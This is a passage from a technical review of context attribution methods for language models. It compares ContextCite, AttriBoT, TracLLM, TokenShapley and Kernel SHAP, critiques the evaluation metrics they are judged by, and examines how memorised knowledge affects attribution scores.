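A low score for a fact the model already learned is a problem for someone who wants to see the knowledge behind an answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant that recommends a function from pandas, a Python library. A passage in the context correctly states that the function works in version 1.x, but the model may have learned this in training. If the passage scores near zero, software that discards low-scoring text would remove the line a programmer needs to check the advice.

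This is why Trinh and colleagues want such a passage to score high anyway. They call a passage necessary if the answer becomes wrong without it. By that definition, A isn't necessary for the second model, which would usually still answer correctly. The reason to give A a high score must then be that it supports the answer, which makes the requirement close to corroborative attribution.

### Putting chosen text into the weights

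Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know which facts a model has memorised. In a July 2026 study, Trinh and colleagues controlled this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on text from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. WMDP comes with "retain" and "forget" collections for experiments on making models forget. The researchers trained on the retain collection for cybersecurity and left out the forget collection.

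They then built a dataset of 1,987 questions, WMDP-Cyber++, in three steps:

1. For each question, a search retrieves ten candidate passages from each collection.
2. GPT-4o scores the candidates, and the best three from each collection stay.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the six shuffled passages as one document, with markers that preserve their origin.

Three of the six passages are therefore labeled "in-weight" and the other three "in-context". When the models were given no context, fine-tuning raised their accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. Trinh and colleagues take this to confirm that the models learned the material.

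The gains are surprisingly large, though. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) lists the search terms for the retain collection, which include databases, operating systems and web development. It is not obvious why such text would teach a model to answer nearly every question about hacking. Trinh and colleagues say the questions and answers in one of their tests come from the training data, so the models may have trained on the questions themselves and memorised answers that the "in-weight" passages don't contain.

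The "in-context" passages may not contain the answers either. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on making models forget, found a keyword from the correct answer in the forget collection for 46.1% of the questions. But its researchers inspected five of these matches, a very small sample, and four were coincidental. For example, a question about Windows passwords matched a document about Android graphics memory because both contained a form of the word "special". The researchers estimate that a model could learn the answers to only 10–15% of the questions from the collection.

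The labels therefore indicate reliably which collection a passage came from, but much less reliably whether it supports the answer. They also correlate with topic, since the forget collection covers offensive security and the retain collection covers general computing.

### Measures based on correct answers

Trinh and colleagues measure accuracy instead of the probability of the original answer. Let $a_{\text{none}}$ and $a_{\text{full}}$ be the model's accuracy without context and with the full context, $a_{\text{top}}$ its accuracy with only the $k$ highest-scored passages, and $a_{\text{rest}}$ its accuracy with those passages removed. Then

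$$\text{Util} = \frac{a_{\text{top}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{rest}}}{a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{BCS} = \sqrt{\text{Util} \times \text{RmI}}.$$

Util is the share of the context's benefit that the top passages recover alone, and RmI is the share that disappears without them. Suppose accuracy is 40% without context, 60% with all of it, 52% with only the top passage, and 55% with everything except that passage. Util is then 12/20 = 0.60, RmI is 5/20 = 0.25, and BCS is 0.39. The researchers calculate BCS on the base model so that knowledge gained in fine-tuning can't hide a passage's effect.

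*Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned model. It uses *rank-biased overlap*, a weighted average of the share of passages that the two rankings have in common among their top one, top two, top three and so on. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the first place matters most. The *attribution preservation score* (APS) combines the two measures:

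$$\text{APS} = \frac{2 \times \text{BCS} \times \text{CAC}}{\text{BCS} + \text{CAC}}.$$

The results for Qwen3-32B at $k=3$ were:

| | Util | RmI | BCS | CAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| TracLLM | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

TracLLM's top three passages recovered the full benefit of the context, but leaving them out removed less than half of that benefit, so the other passages could partly replace them. TracLLM also had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$.

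The ratios can be very unstable if the context hardly improves accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, all 18 values of Util and RmI for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimals, as we would expect if the full context had added only about eight correct answers. Such a small gain would also explain why TracLLM's RmI fell from 0.75 at $k=1$ to 0.38 at $k=2$, as if removing two passages did less harm than removing one.

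*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) uses a similar ratio but divides by the benefit of the gold evidence alone. It treats the ratio as invalid when that benefit is zero or negative, which can happen because the model already knows the answers. It also reports plain accuracy measures and the number of valid groups of questions. Similar figures for WMDP-Cyber++ would make its small differences easier to judge.

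### Should the ranking stay the same?

CAC was between 0.34 and 0.56 across the four methods and three models. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on what the model knows as well as on the context. In their view, a faithful ranking should stay the same after the model learns a passage's content, because a passage that contributed to the answer before still does.

That conflicts with the usual meaning of contributive attribution. In the example with sentence A, the true effect of removal is 2.89 for one model and 0.05 for the other, so a method that gives A the same score for both must be wrong about at least one. The ranking can also change for good reasons. If fine-tuning teaches a model the content of one passage but not another, the first should no longer rank above the second. If the model no longer needs any of the passages, their order may be mostly noise. Trinh and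 colleagues themselves describe an attribution score as a property of the context and the model together.

The two models may also give different answers. Llama's accuracy without context rose by 34 percentage points, so at least a third of its answers in that condition changed. If this also happens when the context is present, CAC often compares explanations of different answers.

Two rankings of six passages that differ only in the order of the top two have a CAC of about 0.5, while two random rankings average slightly above 0.3. TracLLM's values of 0.34 to 0.37 are therefore close to chance, and ContextCite's 0.56 could reflect fairly small changes in ranking. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text, or running each method twice on the same model, could show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge.

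After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, while those from TokenShapley, which depend on the similarity of internal states, changed only slightly. Removal-based scores should fall if the model relies less on the text. The result supports the claim that knowledge stored in the model's weights lowers these scores, but it doesn't show that the lower scores are wrong.

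### Telling the two kinds of passage apart

The last measure, *source separation precision* (SSP), is the share of passages that a method labels correctly as in-weight or in-context. The methods don't produce such labels, so Trinh and colleagues derived them from the scores. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as in-context if it has at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth here. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the cut-off depends on $p$, which measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model recovers the answer without context. A passage counts as in-context if its score is positive and at least $p/(1+p)$ of the highest score, which is 47% at $p=0.9$.

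No method did much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. The thresholds don't seem to be the problem, because the researchers also tried every possible threshold on the two 8B models and again found results near chance.

But the choice of questions makes this outcome likely even for a perfect removal-based method. SSP uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context but the base model doesn't. Removing either kind of passage should make little difference, because the fine-tuned model already knows the answer. The rules also have no label for irrelevant text, so an irrelevant passage that scores zero counts as in-weight. A low score could mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows the answer, and the study was meant to expose this ambiguity.

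SSP shows that users shouldn't infer from a low score that a passage was in the training data. But it doesn't fairly test whether the score measures the passage's effect on an answer, because that effect is distinct from the passage's origin.

### Looking inside the model

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) try to tell from a model's internal state whether an answer came from memory or from the passage it was given. They first test whether the model can supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it can, they delete the name from the passage, so the model has to recall it from memory. If it can't, they leave the name in, so the model has to get it from the passage. This gives over 24,000 examples per model in which only one source is available.

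They then train a *probe*, a small classifier, to distinguish the two cases from the model's internal values. The best probes reached an F1 score of 0.96, compared with about 0.65 to 0.68 for classifiers given only the text of the passages. This is good evidence that the model's internal values differ between reading a name and remembering it.

When the researchers paired known facts with unrelated passages, the probe also correctly attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's words, accuracy fell to 0.724 for a linear probe and 0.541 for a more complex one, so the probes probably respond in part to repeated words.

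When the model knew the fact and the passage also supplied it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If the probe is right, models often use a passage even when they could answer without it, and a removal score near zero doesn't mean the model didn't use the text. But nobody knows the correct labels for these answers, and the training examples included no such cases. The probe also classifies the answer as a whole and doesn't identify which passage it came from.

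### Running the model without the context

A simpler check is to measure the answer's probability once with no context at all. The difference

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid Q)$$

is the effect of the whole context. It is 2.89 for the first model in the example and 0.05 for the second. If the difference is large but every individual score is small, copies are a likely reason. A small difference usually means that the model didn't need the context, though it can also hide supporting and contradicting passages that cancel out.

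*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies this comparison to each token of an answer. It finds the tokens that depend on the context by comparing the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without it. This can identify a single date that came from a document, even in a sentence the model could otherwise have written unaided.

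Other researchers remove questions that models can answer without the context. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, had three models attempt its 1,604 questions without the case files and dropped the 190 (11.8%) that at least two answered correctly. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (2025) kept only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without context. For attribution, the filter should use the model under test, since another model may know different facts. Filtering also removes the cases where a low score is hardest to interpret, so a method that does well on the remaining questions may still mislead users about facts the model knows.

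*Cited but Unused* tested how well no-context comparisons identify answers that came from memory. It changed a value, often a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, the paper labelled the original claim as coming from the context. If the model repeated the old value, the paper labelled the claim as coming from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 4.6% with date changes of 2 to 5 years to 16.3% with changes of 120 to 200 years.

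Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without context distinguished the two kinds of claim with an average AUC of 0.79, while leave-one-out reached only 0.54 to 0.67. But most of the useful signal came from the prediction without context, so the comparison mainly measures what the model already knew. A model that knows Askin's party might still have used the article to state it, and its prediction without the article would be the same whether it had or not.

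## How the choice of metric changes which method wins

Besides their accuracy-based measures, Trinh and colleagues ran the two standard removal tests on ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, with the same three models and five datasets for all four. For Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, the results were:

| | Drop, k = 1 | Drop, k = 3 | Drop, k = 5 | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.66 | 107.86 | 120.02 | 0.96 |
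| AttriBoT | 99.75 | 138.81 | 146.37 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 50.23 | 119.22 | 147.34 | 0.76 |
| TokenShapley | 49.81 | 113.93 | 140.27 | 0.56 |

AttriBoT wins if we remove one source ($k=1$), TracLLM wins if we remove five ($k=5$), and ContextCite has the highest LDS. ContextCite also goes from second place at $k=1$ to last at $k=5$, behind even TokenShapley, which has by far the lowest LDS. TracLLM's lead at $k=5$ is under 1%, and the study gives no confidence intervals, so it could easily be noise. ContextCite's drop at $k=5$ is 19% below the best, a gap that is harder to dismiss as noise.

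### How often the order changes

Trinh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two metrics rank the methods similarly. We can check this by taking every pair of methods in each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and counting how often two metrics disagree about which of the pair is better:

| Metrics compared | Reversed pairs, all four methods (of 90) | Reversed pairs, without TokenShapley (of 45) |
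|---|---|---|
| Drop at k = 1 and LDS | 16 | 14 |
| Drop at k = 3 and LDS | 9 | 8 |
| Drop at k = 5 and LDS | 19 | 18 |
| Drop at k = 1 and drop at k = 5 | 23 | 20 |

When all four methods are included, the drop and the LDS agree on about four fifths of the pairs or more, but much of this agreement comes from TokenShapley, which has the lowest LDS in every setting and nearly always the smallest drop. Among the other three methods, the LDS and the drop at $k=5$ disagree on 40% of pairs. Two versions of the same metric, the drop at $k=1$ and the drop at $k=5$, disagree the most. For comparison, giving credit for copies reversed the order of 11.4% of the pairs of citation systems in the MMDocRAG benchmark.

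Changing the metric affects which method wins more than it affects the full ranking. ContextCite has the highest LDS in all 15 settings. AttriBoT has the largest drop at $k=1$ in 12 of them, but only three at $k=5$. ContextCite has the largest drop at $k=5$ in ten settings and ties for first in another.

AttriBoT also beats TracLLM in all 15 settings at $k=1$ and loses to it in 11 at $k=5$. TracLLM's scoring may explain this. Trinh and colleagues describe the score as the larger of two numbers: twice the effect of removing the text, and how much the text alone raises the answer's log-probability compared with no context. Leave-one-out gives copies of a fact low scores, but each copy alone makes the answer much more likely. TracLLM can therefore rank them all highly, and removing them together causes a large drop.

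### A result that exact leave-one-out rules out

With Llama-3-8B, ContextCite has a larger drop than AttriBoT at $k=1$ on TyDi QA (64.23 against 38.94), HotpotQA (41.66 against 23.29) and, barely, CNN DailyMail (52.79 against 52.48). Yet the formula that Trinh and colleagues give for AttriBoT is exact leave-one-out, which can't have a smaller drop than another method at $k=1$ if both score the same sources for the same answers.

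One possible explanation is that they ran AttriBoT with some of its approximations. In the AttriBoT paper, Liu and colleagues compared the leave-one-out scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of smaller models used to approximate it. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scored sources included 85% of the sources that stood out for the large model, so an approximation will sometimes miss the most important sentence. But we would expect this to hurt AttriBoT on every dataset, whereas on MS MARCO and Natural Questions its drop is slightly larger than ContextCite's with the same Llama model.

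The change from Llama-3-8B to Qwen3-8B suggests another explanation. On HotpotQA at $k=1$, the drops were:

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 41.66 | 45.20 | 1.1 |
| AttriBoT | 23.29 | 92.24 | 4.0 |
| TracLLM | 22.32 | 88.65 | 4.0 |
| TokenShapley | 0.88 | 3.47 | 3.9 |

The drops of three very different methods grow by almost the same factor, while ContextCite's drop hardly changes. The pattern is similar on TyDi QA and CNN DailyMail, where the drops grow by factors of 1.9 to 4.4 for the other three methods and change by 4% or less for ContextCite. But on Natural Questions, the drops of ContextCite and AttriBoT both grow by a factor of 2.7.

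We would expect a shared factor if Qwen's answers were longer, because a summed drop grows with the length of the answer. ContextCite's drops on the three main datasets may therefore come from different answers, or from a different way of splitting or summing them. This is only an inference from the published numbers. The paper doesn't state the size of the sources on these datasets, the number of ablations or the version of AttriBoT, any of which could matter. The LDS wouldn't reveal such a mismatch, because it uses only the order of the ablations for each answer.

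If this explanation is right, ContextCite's last place on TyDi QA at $k=5$ may have little to do with the metric. The results for Qwen3-32B and for the two additional datasets show no sign of the problem, which leaves nine settings to compare. AttriBoT ranks first at $k=1$ in all nine, but at $k=5$ it ranks behind both ContextCite and TracLLM in eight of them.

The reversal between values of $k$ therefore remains, but it is small. In those eight settings, AttriBoT's drop is 0.4% to 5% larger than ContextCite's at $k=1$, and ContextCite's is 1% to 11% larger at $k=5$. For many purposes, the two methods are about equally good. The exception is Qwen3-32B on CNN DailyMail, where AttriBoT's drop is 15% larger at $k=1$ and 3% larger at $k=5$.

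### Built-in advantages

These results partly reflect how the methods work. Leave-one-out is built for single removals, and ContextCite learns from the same kind of random ablation that the LDS uses. Trinh and colleagues object that such tests favour methods that share the tests' assumptions.

The AttriBoT paper also uses a metric that favors its own method. Liu and colleagues computed exact leave-one-out scores for the large model, used a statistical outlier test to pick out the sources with unusually high scores, and measured how near the top each method ranked those sources. Exact leave-one-out would get a perfect result by definition, and ContextCite loses points whenever it disagrees with leave-one-out, even if it is right. For example, suppose a context contains two copies of the key fact and a third sentence with a modest effect. Only the third sentence would stand out under leave-one-out,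 so a method that ranked the two copies first would do badly.

This is a reasonable test for Liu and colleagues' purpose of approximating leave-one-out with little compute. They found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's agreement with leave-one-out with several orders of magnitude less compute. This result isn't evidence that AttriBoT's scores are more accurate in general, and they advise users to remove duplicated text before using the method.

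TracLLM may benefit in a similar way from accuracy-based scoring. It leads in seven of nine settings by BCS. The two halves of BCS, accuracy with only the top passages and accuracy without them, closely resemble the two numbers in TracLLM's own score. By log-probability drop, TracLLM has the largest drop in only one of 45 comparisons and ties for the largest in another. The metric may not be the only reason the winner changes, because the accuracy-based results come from different data, sets of six cybersecurity passages. When the measure also rewards rankings that stay the same after fine-tuning, TokenShapley has the best combined score for Qwen3-8B at $k=3$.

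Defenders of removal tests can reply that contributive attribution is meant to predict the effects of removing sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge a method by how well it predicts what happens when sources are included or excluded. On that view, a method fitted to removals has no unfair advantage over one that compares wording, because it measures the right thing. ContextCite could also fail the test, since its surrogate may fit the ablations it was trained on but predict new ones badly.

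I find no good answer to this reply as a defence of ablation in general, but it doesn't settle which removals should count.

The method that best predicts whether deleting one sentence would change the answer may not be the best for someone who plans to cut the context in half, because they need accurate predictions for large removals.

A win for exact leave-one-out at $k=1$ is also uninformative, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the scores. The drop for exact leave-one-out is more useful as an upper bound for the other methods. If AttriBoT's drop is close to that bound, ContextCite reaches at least 95% of it in eight of the nine consistent settings, and 87% for Qwen3-32B on CNN DailyMail.

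Leave-one-out has a clearer lead in a test that doesn't use ablation to judge the ranking. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu and colleagues built contexts around two documents that supported different correct answers, then added documents that repeated some of this information. They measured what share of the answers the top-ranked documents together covered. Over 1,200 conditions, leave-one-out covered 79.2%, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking, while ContextCite covered 10.5 points more than random. Leave-one-out's lead is surprising because repeated information should be hard for it. However, the sources were whole documents, and the paper recommends leave-one-out.

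The choice of test documents can also change which method wins. In the same study's padding tests, described earlier, similarity measures beat leave-one-out when the padding was unrelated to the question but lost when the padding was on the same topic.

### The conflict over Kernel SHAP

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite identified more influential sources than Kernel SHAP. Pan and colleagues found the opposite. With 40 calls to the model per answer, Kernel SHAP had a larger drop than ContextCite in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and $k$. The two comparisons differ in several ways:

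| | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Datasets | TyDi QA, MS MARCO | TyDi QA, HotpotQA, CNN DailyMail |
| Sources | Sentences | Sentences |
| Calls per answer | 32 to 256 | 40 |
| Text scored | Each sentence of the answer | The whole answer |
| Drop | Sum over tokens | Average per token |

Both studies used sentences as sources, so source size can't explain the conflict. The choice between summing and averaging over tokens matters only for dataset averages. The studies may also have used different versions of their shared dataset, TyDi QA, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the English part, while Pan and colleagues describe theirs as multilingual. The gap between the methods was largest on TyDi QA, where the drop with Llama at $k=1$ was 0.596 for Kernel SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite.

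The number of calls matters. On HotpotQA with Llama, Kernel SHAP's drop at $k=1$ rose from 0.265 with 20 calls to 0.475 with 40. ContextCite was better at changing the rewritten answer with 20 calls (BERTScore 0.605 against 0.668, where lower is better), and Kernel SHAP was better with 40 (0.562 against 0.601). Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that ContextCite's advantage was greatest with few ablations. But they found it ahead with larger numbers too, so the number of calls can't be the whole explanation.

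A more important difference may be what each study varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared two ways of weighting the ablations when fitting a sparse linear surrogate. Pan and colleagues compared two complete implementations. Their version of Kernel SHAP fits the average log-probability per token, which is the same quantity that their test measures, while ContextCite fits log-odds. The two scales can differ a lot for likely answers:

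| Change in probability | Fall in log-probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 2.30 | 2.31 |

A surrogate fitted to log-odds treats these two changes as nearly equal, but the second counts almost four times as much in the test. The mismatch would matter mainly for short answers, because long answers usually have such low probabilities that the two scales almost coincide.

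Pan and colleagues also ran Kernel SHAP through a commercial service but ran ContextCite on their own server, because ContextCite's software requires the model's full output distribution. The two copies of the model may have behaved differently. ContextCite's published formula requires only the probability of the answer, so it should have been possible to run both methods through the same service.

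Even within this study, the winner can depend on the metric. With Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, Kernel SHAP has the larger drop at every $k$, but ContextCite has the slightly better BERTScore each time. The two papers therefore don't really contradict each other. One supports equal weighting when the rest of the procedure stays the same, and the other shows that a particular Kernel SHAP implementation did better with 40 calls. Neither shows which method would win if both fitted the same quantity to the same answers.

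### What a comparison has to report

Every method in a comparison should score the same saved answers, with the same sources and the same way of removing them. Papers should also report the average answer length and the number of sources per context. Readers could then tell whether ContextCite's odd results in the four-method comparison come from a difference in answer length. It would also help to run exact leave-one-out on a small sample. If any method beats it at $k=1$, there is an error or a difference in set-up.

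Identifying what the researchers ran requires a method's settings as well as its name. AttriBoT can use different stand-in models and discard different amounts of text, which changes the compute it needs by orders of magnitude. ContextCite can use 32 ablations or 256. Results at several budgets are more informative than results at one, because methods improve at different rates. On HotpotQA at $k=3$, CAMAB's drop was almost the same with 60 calls (0.691) as with 100 (0.693), while Kernel SHAP's rose from 0.666 to 0.704, overtaking CAMAB's.

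A paper that reports the drop needs to state whether it sums or averages over tokens, and to include results for $k=1$ and at least one larger $k$. A paper that reports the LDS needs to give the number of ablations and the share of sources they remove. A random baseline makes both metrics easier to interpret.

A ranking of methods is more convincing if it also holds on a test that doesn't involve removing context. Pan and colleagues compared CAMAB and Kernel SHAP with human labels on 200 HotpotQA questions. Annotators had marked CAMAB's top sentence in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for Kernel SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. With the same 40 calls, CAMAB also led on HotpotQA by log-probability drop and by BERTScore, so its lead there doesn't depend on a single metric. Pan and colleagues didn't include ContextCite in the test with human labels.

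Finally, when the gap between two methods is small, papers should report a confidence interval for the difference on the same answers, along with the number of answers. Pan and colleagues report a sample of 10,000 per dataset in the main text but 1,000 in the appendix. The smaller number is probably right, since Trinh and colleagues count only 7,410 validation examples in HotpotQA and 5,077 in TyDi QA. It would also help to report the share of answers on which each method wins, since a few very large drops can distort an average.
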